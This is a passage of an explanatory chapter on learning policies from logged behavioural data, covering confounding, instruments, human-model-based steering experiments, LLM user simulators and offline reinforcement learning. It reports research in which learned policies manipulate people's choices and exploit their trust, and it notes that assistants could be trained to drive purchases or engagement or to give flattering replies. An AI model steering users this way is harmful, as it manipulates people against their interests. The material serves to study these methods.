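Companies that can't estimate how people will respond often use forecasts of their behavior instead. For the financial-aid reminders described earlier, targeting the students least likely to file did worse than choosing at random. Targeting those most likely to file did well, and Athey and colleagues found that it even beat using direct estimates of each student's response when the university could remind a large share of students. But in the example with regular and lapsing users, the people least likely to return gain the most, so neither rule works everywhere.

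The study's best rule relied on this formula:

P(file) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(x) − βt))

Here α(x) measures how inclined a student with characteristics x is to file without a reminder, t is 1 with a reminder and 0 without, and β is the strength of the reminder. β is the same for everyone, but its effect in percentage points depends on how likely the student already was to file. With β = 0.25, a reminder raises a 5% chance of filing by 1.3 points, a 50% chance by 6.2 points, and a 95% chance by 1.1 points. The rule therefore first reminds students whose chance of filing is near 50%.

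The researchers can estimate α(x) from old records, but they need the experiment to estimate β. Random assignment also let them score every targeting rule on the same data, including rules that nobody had used. Athey and colleagues cite a similar result for customer retention, where Ascarza (2018) found that targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect.

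Even with random assignment, individual responses are hard to estimate. The main method in the study, a *causal forest*, averages 3,000 decision trees that split students into groups with different responses. When Athey and colleagues checked its estimates against students it hadn't seen, the real differences in response were only about 55% to 79% as large as the forest estimated. If a system learns individual responses from confounded logs, its estimates will have this noise as well as the bias.

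### Instruments

The dependable remedy is to randomize some interventions while the logs are being collected. For logs that already exist, there are only partial answers.

One way to deal with hidden causes is to look for an *instrument*, something that changed which intervention people received but had no other connection to how they behaved. Gordon and colleagues used one to get their experimental benchmark. Facebook had randomly assigned people to the test group, but it hadn't randomly chosen who in that group saw the ad. The assignment is a valid instrument for seeing the ad as long as it affects purchases only through the ad.

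In the retailer's campaign from the earlier study, for example, 0.045% of the test group bought something, compared with 0.033% of the control group, a difference of 0.012 percentage points. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad. If the ad had no effect on the rest of the group, the whole difference comes from that 37%, and the effect on them is 0.012 / 0.37, or about 0.032 percentage points. This calculation never compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't, so it doesn't matter why some people saw it.

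Ordinary logs sometimes contain accidental instruments. For example, ad platforms spread an advertiser's budget over the day and may leave the advertiser out of some auctions for reasons that have little to do with the user.

An analyst can't tell from the log whether an accidental instrument is valid. Suppose a server fault blocks all reminders one evening for a random set of users. This is a valid natural experiment only if the fault affected returns solely through the reminders. If it also made the app slow, fewer of those users would return for that reason, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the drop to the missing reminders. Even a valid instrument reveals the effect only for people whose intervention it changed, and others may respond differently.

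### Bounds on hidden confounding

Instead of assuming that there are no hidden confounders, analysts can assume that their influence is limited and work out the range of answers that fit the log. Kallus and Zhou use this idea to choose policies. Let ẽ be the propensity estimated from the log, and e the true propensity, which may also depend on things the log leaves out. Their assumption limits how far apart the odds can be:

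1/Γ ≤ [ e / (1 − e) ] ÷ [ ẽ / (1 − ẽ) ] ≤ Γ

The analyst picks Γ (capital gamma, unrelated to the discount factor). Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and a larger Γ allows more. If the usual weight is w = 1/ẽ, the true weight can lie anywhere from 1 + (w − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(w − 1).

In the reminder log without user types, every weight is 2, so Γ = 1.5 allows weights from 1.67 to 2.5. To find the highest return rate that reminders could produce, give the largest weight to the 400 reminded people who returned and the smallest to the 600 who didn't. Then divide by the total weight:

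(400 × 2.5) / (400 × 2.5 + 600 × 1.67) = 50%

Swapping the weights gives the lowest return rate for people with a reminder, 31%. For people without one, the range is 54% to 73%. Even in the best case for reminders, they seem to lower the return rate by 4 points.

This conclusion is wrong, because the true effect is a gain of 7.5 points. The mistake was the choice of Γ, which should have been 4. In the log, the odds of getting a reminder appear to be 1, but the true odds were 0.25 for regular users and 4 for lapsing users. With Γ = 4, the effect could be anything from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 42. This range contains the true effect but is too wide to act on. Once Γ exceeds about 1.6, we can't tell from the log whether reminders help or hurt.

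Kallus and Zhou deal with wide ranges by comparing every policy with a baseline, such as the current standard of care. Their method picks the policy whose worst case relative to the baseline is best. If no policy beats the baseline for every allowed set of weights, the method keeps the baseline. They prove that if Γ is large enough, the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows.

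Suppose the app's baseline policy is to remind everybody. The method keeps this policy with Γ = 4, but with Γ = 1.5 it stops all reminders, and the return rate falls from 55% to 47.5%.

Analysts can't determine the right Γ from the log, so they need some other way to choose it. Kallus and Zhou discuss leaving out a recorded variable, such as age, to see how much the propensities change. The analyst then judges whether anything unrecorded could matter as much as age does. This is a sensible starting point, but the Facebook results suggest that it can fail badly. For one of those campaigns, the hidden variable would have had to be several times as informative as everything in the log combined.

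The worst case is also pessimistic, because it assumes the hidden cause distorts every record as much as Γ allows. If hidden causes affect only a few unusual people, an analyst can add a limit on the average distortion. This narrows the range, but the analyst must then choose a second number that can't be estimated from the log.

Later work keeps the same basic assumption and improves the calculation. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, compute worst-case lower bounds on a policy's value and list recommendations and online ads among the applications. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive exact formulas for the worst case and combine them with doubly robust estimation. They present this as a complement to instruments, which are often unavailable. Both papers deal with single decisions.

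### Sequences and conversations

Hidden causes are harder to deal with over a sequence of decisions. If the analyst multiplies the weights for each step, the uncertainty multiplies too. With a usual weight of 2 at each step and Γ = 1.5, the product after ten steps could be anywhere from about 165 to about 9,500. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the odds bound to systems that make decisions indefinitely. The bound limits how much a hidden cause can change the old policy's choice in each state, and the analyst still has to supply Γ.

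Hidden causes also tend to last. Someone lonely this week will probably be lonely next week, and this may affect both what the system sends and how the person responds each time. An alternative to bounds is to infer the hidden cause from earlier behavior, as Hong and colleagues do when they estimate a partner's current strategy. In the reminder example, a record of past visits would probably separate regular users from lapsing ones quite well. But this works only as far as past behavior reveals the hidden cause, and nobody can tell from the log how much of it remains hidden.

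Research on persuasive chatbots shows how easily the assumption slips in. Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, used 1,017 logged conversations in which one person tried to get another to donate to charity. They trained a model to generate the replies that different arguments might have drawn, and then used reinforcement learning on the generated conversations to learn which argument to use next. The model has the form

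next reply = f(current reply, persuader's message, noise)

where the noise is independent of the other two inputs. This rules out hidden confounders by assumption. But the current reply is only the last thing the potential donor wrote. If the donor mentioned money trouble five messages earlier, that could influence both the persuader's next argument and the donor's response to it. The remark is in the log but not in the model's state, so for the model it is a hidden cause.

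The team also used a causal discovery algorithm to find which donor reactions led to which persuader arguments. In one example, the algorithm found that reluctance to donate leads persuaders to make logical appeals, so the system replaced what the persuader had said with a logical appeal. But such a link describes what persuaders tend to do, which is the logging policy, so it isn't evidence that logical appeals work on reluctant donors.

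In that example, the real donation was 5 cents, and a model predicted a donation of $1.00 after the substituted argument. To find out whether people would really give more, Zeng and colleagues would have to try the new policy on them.

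## Can a system steer people by first learning to imitate them?

Zeng and colleagues trained their persuasion policy on model-generated replies, which is one version of a two-stage method. Researchers first fit a *human model* to logs so that it predicts what a person will do next. They then freeze this model and use it in place of people while a policy learns, by trial and error, how to get the behavior it is rewarded for.

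The first stage is ordinary prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is everything a person has seen and done up to step t, aₜ is what they did next, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to that action. The sum covers every step of every person in the log. In the second stage, θ is fixed, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The expectation is over simulated people, whose actions are drawn from p_θ. If training could also change θ, it could raise the reward just by making the simulated people more compliant.

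The direct method described earlier also replaces people with a response model, but only to score a policy. A human model also predicts how each action affects later steps, so a policy trained against it can learn plans. This training needs no propensities and avoids the products of ratios that can grow out of control over a long sequence. But the quality of the policy depends on the accuracy of the model. If an app mostly reminded users who were already lapsing, a model fitted to its logs may predict that reminders drive people away, and a policy trained against that model will avoid sending them.

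### Hiding payouts in a choice task

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried the method on real people in three simple tasks. In the first, a player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times, and a smiley or sad face then shows whether each choice earned a cent. Before each choice, the policy decides whether each square will pay out. The researchers picked one square in advance as the target, and the policy earns a reward whenever the player chooses it.

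The policy had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, because rewarding only the target would make it easy to steer players there. With rewards split equally, a player has no obvious reason to choose the target more than half the time.

The human model was a tiny recurrent neural network, with at most ten units, that carried a summary of the game so far from each step to the next. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted it to games that 484 people had played under ordinary payout schedules, then trained the policy against it. They tried 18 combinations of training settings and checked each at nine points during training. To find the best of the resulting policies, they ran each one against 2,000 simulated players, for a total of 324,000 games. They then tested the chosen policy on 157 people.

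In that test, the network kept a running summary of each person's play, which the policy used to set the next payouts. The players chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for simulated players, so real people showed about three quarters of the predicted shift away from 50%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been smaller because the people in the test differed from those in the training data. Another likely reason is that a policy selected for doing well against a model will exploit the model's mistakes as well as people's habits.

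The researchers could see how the policy worked by running it against the human model, which is also a convenient way to audit such a policy. Its main tactic relies on players never seeing what the other square would have paid. The policy must place 25 payouts on the non-target square, and it does so when the player is unlikely to choose that square. If the chance is 10% each time, the player will find only two or three of the 25 on average.

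A typical game began with a run of payouts on the target. Once the player had settled on it, the policy started to use up the non-target payouts, which the player did not see. It also paid out on the target less often, which saved payouts for later and barely changed what the player did. If the player strayed to the other square, the policy paid out on the target more often for a while.

The policy could also adapt to particular players. One simulated player tended to try the non-target square, find nothing, and return to the target on the next trial. The policy assigned a non-target payout to that next trial, when the player had just left the non-target square.

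### Errors and trust

The second task measures how well people can hold back a habitual response. A player sees 350 shapes, one at a time, and must press the space bar for the common shape, which makes up 90% of them, and do nothing for the rare one. The policy controlled only the order of the shapes, and its goal was to cause mistakes. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the human model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. This time the policy got no information about the player, so it could not adapt to individual players.

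The 139 people who played against the policy made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The researchers collected the random-order data first instead of randomly assigning people to the two orders, so some of the difference could come from who took part. They call the increase modest but note that such a simple task leaves little room for influence. In the random-order data, people made more mistakes on the rare shape later in the task, and the policy put more of the rare shapes toward the end. It still spread them out, whereas a single late burst would have required players to stay alert only briefly.

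The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, the player gets 20 units and can invest any share of them with a trustee. The investment triples, and the trustee, played by the policy, returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the human model to data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. Those players generally invested more after a generous repayment.

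They trained two policies against the same model. The first was rewarded for whatever it kept in each round, so it had to repay enough to keep players investing, but as little as possible beyond that. It began with high repayments, cut them sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. When a player invested very little early on, it sent back up to 75% to encourage them. Against 209 people, it made significantly more than either a random trustee or the second policy.

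The same human model was also used to train a second policy to treat people fairly instead of exploiting them, by changing only the reward. This policy was rewarded only at the end, and the reward was larger the smaller the gap between the two players' total earnings. If the player invests 10 units and keeps 10, the trustee receives 30 and can leave both with 20 by sending back a third. But if the player invests fewer than 5, the player comes out ahead even when the trustee repays nothing. The policy responded to small early investments with large repayments, which widened the gap in that round but encouraged the player to invest more later, when the policy could close the gap. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap than the random trustee or the profit-seeking policy did.

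In these experiments, nothing hidden about the players affected the payouts, shapes or repayments in the training data, so there were no confounders to bias the human models. Commercial logs rarely have this advantage.

### Fitting the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the choice task with artificial players that followed *Q-learning*. In Q-learning as a theory of human choice, people keep a running estimate of each option's reward, adjust it a little after each result, and usually pick the option with the higher estimate. They fitted a model to 1,000 of these artificial players and trained a policy against it. The policy then got the Q-learning players themselves, rather than the model, to choose the target 73.4% of the time.

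Its tactics were quite different. In the first half, it gave rewards only occasionally on the target and never on the other square, which was enough to keep a Q-learner mostly on the target. It saved the other square's rewards for late in the game, when it also rewarded the target more to cancel their effect.

When the researchers swapped the policies, most of the influence disappeared. The policy trained for people got the model of Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the policy trained for Q-learners got the human model to choose it 58.1% of the time. Both tests used models, so nobody knows exactly how live players would have responded to the second policy.

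Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found the same thing in simulations of this task. A fixed payout schedule optimized for a Q-learner got it to choose the target 64% of the time, and an adaptive policy got 70%. When they optimized for a different theory of choice, the figures were 53% and 52%. A simple rule that puts all of the target's payouts first and all of the other square's last got 55%, so optimizing for the wrong model worked slightly less well than following this rule.

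Q-learning is probably wrong about how people learn in ways that matter for steering them. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analyzed a large dataset of people learning from rewards and found that successful models need several flexible memories that keep a rich record of the past, not just a single running estimate for each option. For example, the tactic for steering players who alternate between options depends on the order of their recent choices, which a running estimate of payouts doesn't record.

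### Quantitative models against intuition

Dan and Loewenstein designed the choice task for a public competition to find out whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than psychological intuition does. Teams submitted ways of allocating the payouts, again with 25 for each option over 100 trials, and the organizers tested them on 3,521 people. One track was for fixed schedules, of which about 6 × 10⁴⁶ satisfy the rules, and the other was for programs that adapt to each player.

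Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that the quantitative approach was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the study, the best schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration). CATIE combines several tendencies that basic Q-learning leaves out, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. According to the release, the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition.

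The quantitative model that won the fixed track led the best intuitive schedule by only about one percentage point, though, and an intuitive program won the adaptive track. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe that program, RaCaS, in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. They tested two versions against the top fixed schedule and found leads of 3 to 8 points and 2 to 7 points (95% confidence intervals), which puts that schedule at roughly 65%, about five points below RaCaS. Their own fixed schedule, designed by intuition, got about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result, according to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account of the competition.

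RaCaS is meant to exploit people's liking for patterns. Its designers got the idea when colleagues testing their fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The target first gives a reward on every second click, then on every third, fourth and fifth, so that players who stick with it can discover and confirm each new pattern. If a player tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only after the player returns. As in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, rewards on the other option mostly fall where the player won't see them.

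Steering left the players slightly worse off. They found about 25 payouts on average, which is what random choices would have earned. Those who divided their choices most evenly found 28.

RaCaS reached 69.8% and the learned policy of Dezfouli and colleagues reached 70% in the same task with different groups of people. A good psychological idea can therefore do as well as machine learning, at least in a task this small. But the learned policy didn't need such an idea, only a target and records of ordinary play. A company that keeps logs already has something like those records.

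### Language models that play users

A conversation is harder to simulate than a choice between two squares, because a person can reply with anything. The simplest approach is to instruct a language model to act as a customer or a student, let an assistant talk to it thousands of times, and reward the assistant for conversations that go well. This approach uses no logs and relies on what the model learned about people in its general training. Companies also train these models to be helpful and clear, which real users often aren't.

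Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulated users match real people. They took a benchmark of 165 tasks in which an AI agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and had 451 people play the customers instead. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. A 100-point index measured similarity in how the customers communicated, shared information, sought clarification and reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded, and how the customers rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

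Simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong they suggested another approach where a person might complain. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators.

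The simulators' ratings were also too high. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale. The benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the database ends up in the right state, also agreed poorly with people's judgments. People considered 71% of the conversations that the score counted as failures to be successful. A policy trained in this setting could therefore learn the wrong things from both the simulated customer's behavior and the reward.

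Newer models may be no better at this. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of conversations when three recent frontier models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. But the agent in *MIMESIS* was GPT-5.5, and Zhou and colleagues had measured the same 63.6% for people with the older GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* took its human figure from Zhou and colleagues, part of the gap comes from the better agent.

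The people in this benchmark, mostly English speakers in the United States, were also acting. They were paid to follow written instructions, and someone whose own flight has been canceled would probably be less patient. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* by starting from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had a language model extract what each user wanted, and gave these goals to 24 simulators.

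Another model then described each user's behavior, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Mehri and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. This can reveal two different failures, since a simulator may do things that real users rarely do, or never do things that they often do. The team summarized both in one measure of divergence, where 0 means that the two distributions are identical:

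| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest general-purpose model | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real conversations | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Simulators matched people's requests fairly well, but not their style or conversational moves. Most simulators also resembled each other, so testing an assistant on several of them may add little variety. Combining two that behaved differently came closer to real users than either did alone.

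Better instructions don't seem to fix this. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In simulated web searches, *AutoSim* (2026) found that a language model wrote 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8. Changing the prompt altered such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones.

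The alternative is to return to the first stage of the method and fit the simulator to logs of real users. Results so far depend heavily on the test. On writing, the small model UserLM-8b came closer to real users than any of the others, but it had an unfair advantage because its training data overlapped with the test. HumanLM-opinion, another small trained simulator, practically tied with the best models on coding. But on the customer-service tasks, these two scored only 62.0 and 46.9 on the 100-point index. Zhou and colleagues think such models have trouble following the detailed instructions for the role. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

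### Do better simulators make better assistants?

A simulator that resembles people is useful here only if a policy trained on it also works on people, as the one in the choice task did. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant in the same way except for the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. The other was the same model after further training on what real users wrote in WildChat. In both cases, other language models graded the finished conversations, and the grades were the reward.

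Afterward, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. They chose the better response at each of at least five turns. The scores in the table are the grades from conversations with each simulator, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Chosen by people over the untrained assistant |
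|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants do equally well in the first column. With people, however, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator was no better than before training, and it lost to the other assistant in 57.3% of direct comparisons. Its 20-point gain seems to have come from getting better at handling one unusually cooperative partner.

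On a separate benchmark of real requests, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and not statistically significant for math and coding, where the user's reactions matter less. The study with people covered only writing, so it probably shows the method at its best.

On the same benchmark, Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator. Giving it real opening messages and a variety of personalities helped, but the resulting assistant still lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger language model for the role-playing brought no significant gain, whereas enlarging the fine-tuned simulator raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68% to 75%. Apparently, extra capacity helps when the simulator is trained to imitate real people, and otherwise only makes its messages more fluent.

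Phan and colleagues, at Meta, extended the two-stage method. They trained their simulator on human conversations, including some in which users had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it to reproduce 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Then they froze the simulator and trained agents against it. In conversations with nine simulators not used in their training, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

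That is a good sign, but all nine of these test users were simulators. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator also gained 12 points with a simulator it hadn't been trained with, but people still didn't prefer it.

All this work rewarded the assistant for completing tasks or giving good answers. The same procedure would train an assistant to get users to buy something or keep talking, if those were the reward. In either case, the simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behavior changes, as Suh and colleagues point out. Their simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so it had no examples of how people respond to an assistant that behaves differently from those two.

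## What happens when a policy goes beyond the behavior in the data?

A new policy has to act differently from the old one to improve on it, but the more its actions differ, the less evidence the logs contain about how people will respond. *Extrapolation error* is the error a learned model makes about situations or interventions its data do not cover. Some predictions are too high and others too low, but these errors do not cancel out, because the system acts on whichever prediction looks best, and that prediction tends to be too high.

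Suppose a company has written 100 new messages, none of which would change how many people return to its app. A model estimates the effect of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of 100 such estimates is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the model will predict a gain of about 5 points for the message that looks best, even though that message has no effect.

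Searching over more messages makes this worse. The highest predicted gain among 10 useless messages is about 3 points, and among 10,000 it is nearly 8. If the company already has a well-tested message that gains 3 points, the system will replace it with one of the 100 useless ones 99.9% of the time.

Usually some of the new messages do work. If their real effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the message with the highest estimate has a predicted gain of about 5.6 points and a real gain of about 1.1. Choosing by the estimates is still better than choosing at random, but the predicted gain is about five times the real one. This kind of selection may partly explain why the policy in the choice task did better with simulated players (76.4%) than with real people (70%).

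### How errors spread through a sequence

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much damage this does when a system learns a sequence of decisions. As a training method, Q-learning fits the value of each logged action to a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The log supplies the reward r and the next state s′. The maximum is over every action a′ the system could take in s′, including actions the old policy never took. The model extrapolates Q for those actions.

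Suppose that tomorrow an untested message looks 5 points better than the tested ones but is really no better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the value of today's action comes out 4.75 points too high, yesterday's about 4.5 points too high, and so on. If every state has such a message, the errors in the value of today's action add up to 5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 95 points. Even an action that appears thousands of times in the log can get a badly wrong value, because its value depends on the actions the policy would choose afterward.

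When a system can experiment, it tries an action it has overrated, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. A system that learns only from a fixed log can't make that correction. Using simulated robots, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two learners with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one had chosen the actions in the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, a learner trained on an expert's records soon began taking actions the expert wouldn't have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

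### Restricting the choice of actions

The most direct defense is to choose only among actions that resemble those in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on the log to produce actions that the old policy might plausibly have taken in a given state.
2. Draw several candidate actions from this model.
3. Adjust each candidate slightly, within a fixed limit, to add variety.
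4. Choose the candidate with the highest Q-value.

The Q-learning target uses the same restricted choice, so implausible actions can't inflate the values of earlier actions. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalizes states where data is scarce. BCQ imitates the log when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

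Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simplified version of BCQ, which stores values in a table, learns a policy that does at least as well as the logging policy from any state in the log. The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, which is never true of people. In the robot tests, BCQ matched or beat the logging policy on every task. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods, including BCQ's approach, failed to beat the logging policy when all the data came from a single policy. BCQ also can't discover a good message that is unlike anything the company has sent.

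### Lowering the value of unseen actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the value of those with little support in the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-function to minimize

α E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Σₐ μ(a | s) Q(s, a) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

The squared term at the end is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which fits the Q-values of logged actions to their targets. The term log Σ exp Q is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimizing it lowers the Q-values of whichever actions look best. The term after the minus sign is the average Q-value of the actions that the logging policy μ took, and training raises it. The weight α sets how much these two terms count relative to the squared term.

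Suppose an app has always sent message A and never message B, and the model gives A a Q-value of 3 and B a Q-value of 5. If the app picked messages in proportion to exp Q, it would send B 88% of the time. B never appears in the log, so training pushes its Q-value down. Training pushes A's Q-value up equally hard, but the squared term keeps it near the responses in the log. The log has no responses to B, so the squared term doesn't stop B's Q-value from falling well below A's.

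Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. Individual Q-values can still be too high, because the bound applies only to their average under the policy. The proof assumes for simplicity that the log contains every action in every state, so it doesn't cover actions nobody has tried. It also assumes that the logged outcomes are the true effects of each action, so the bound can fail if there is a hidden confounder.

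The price is pessimism. For a single decision, and apart from sampling error, CQL underestimates a policy's value by

α ( Σₐ π(a | s)² / μ(a | s) − 1 )

If the new policy always sends a message that the old one sent half the time, CQL underestimates that message's value by α. If the old policy sent it only 1% of the time, the underestimate is 99α, so the message would have to be far better than the alternatives for CQL to choose it. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL did worse on simulated robots as the share of random behavior in the data rose, although such data also contain fewer good examples to learn from.

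CQL has also worked with real users. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a notification system whose developers chose CQL because a standard form of Q-learning performed worse offline. In a live A/B test, CQL beat the usual approach of relying on supervised predictions. That comparison can't show how much of the gain came from pessimism and how much from planning ahead.

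### Learning only from logged actions

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids guesses about untested actions by never computing their values during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use three steps:

1. Estimate V(s), the value of a better-than-average logged action in each state.
2. Fit Q(s, a) for each logged action to r + γV(s′).
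3. Train the policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)), so that it mostly copies the better ones.

V is an *expectile*, a lopsided average. It minimizes a squared error in which values above V have weight τ and values below it have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5, it is the ordinary average. If half the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V is 5 at τ = 0.5, 7 at τ = 0.7 and 9.9 at τ = 0.99. If only one action in ten is worth 10, V is about 2 at τ = 0.7, so a good but rare message has little effect on the plan.

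Step 2 averages over what happened after each action. This matters with people because a dull message sometimes reaches somebody who was about to open the app anyway. Without the averaging, IQL would overestimate the value of that message.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, V approaches the best value achievable with logged actions as τ approaches 1. The learned policy can combine the good parts of different records, which is how Hong and colleagues hoped to find new ways of influencing people in their cooking game. But a τ close to 1 also favors logged actions whose values are too high by chance. Rawat describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and avoiding this noise. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ lowered IQL's total score by 16%, and changing details such as the learning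 rate lowered it by similar amounts. A company that can't try every setting on its users has to use the imperfect estimators described earlier to pick one.

### Staying close to a base model

A chatbot that chooses among 20,000 words at every step will constantly produce sentences that no log contains. The usual defense is to start from a *base model*, a language model trained on ordinary text, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. The objective is to maximize

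E[ r ] / c − KL(π ‖ p)

Here p is the base model, and c sets how little the reward counts against the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/p) over the replies that the policy produces, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The best policy under this objective has the same form as Liang and Vlassis's, with the base model in place of the logging policy:

π(y) ∝ p(y) exp( r(y) / c )

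A reply that is unlikely under the base model can still become common under the new policy. Suppose the base model is 100 times as likely to give reply A as reply B, but B's estimated reward is 5 points higher. With c = 1, the reward difference multiplies the odds of B over A by e⁵, or about 148, so the policy gives B more often than A. If the reward estimate is wrong, the penalty hasn't stopped the policy from acting on the error.

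The formula doesn't guarantee that the policy's replies are good. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the base model, only the reward determines which one is favored. The same can happen with an honest reply and a flattering one, since both can be ordinary English.

### A test on chatbot users

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) ran an early test with people in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. From this log they trained new bots to get cheerful messages, long conversations and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". The bots also earned reward for asking questions and for staying close to what the user had said. Then 90 people talked to the new bots and rated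 them.

Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum number of words. Many of its sentences made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?" Questions earned reward, so the bot's constant use of them wasn't an estimation error. The nonsense arose because training had taken the bot far from realistic language, where its value estimates were unreliable.

With the KL penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful. Their ratings on five seven-point scales totaled about 14 or more, compared with 11.9 for the bot without the penalty. An adaptation of BCQ scored 10.6. It drew candidates from the base model but ranked them with Q-values that had become unreliable for ordinary language.

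Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the study with 45,179 exchanges and 80 new raters. This time they reported ratings for the base model as well. Reactions such as laughter and positive sentiment are in standard deviations from the average:

| Bot | Total rating (5 to 35) | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.0 | −0.04 |
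| Q-learning, no penalty | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| Adapted BCQ | 10.2 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty and a softer maximum | 11.3 | 0.25 |

The penalty again helped, but every bot in the table trained on the log got lower ratings than the base model. The bot in the last row drew the most positive reactions, but people rated it well below the base model, which had not been trained to draw them. Jaques and colleagues found more repetition in the trained bots and suspect that the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in a small dataset. When they trained bots on one reward at a time, the bot trained to avoid repetition got the highest total, 15.5, about the same as the base model.

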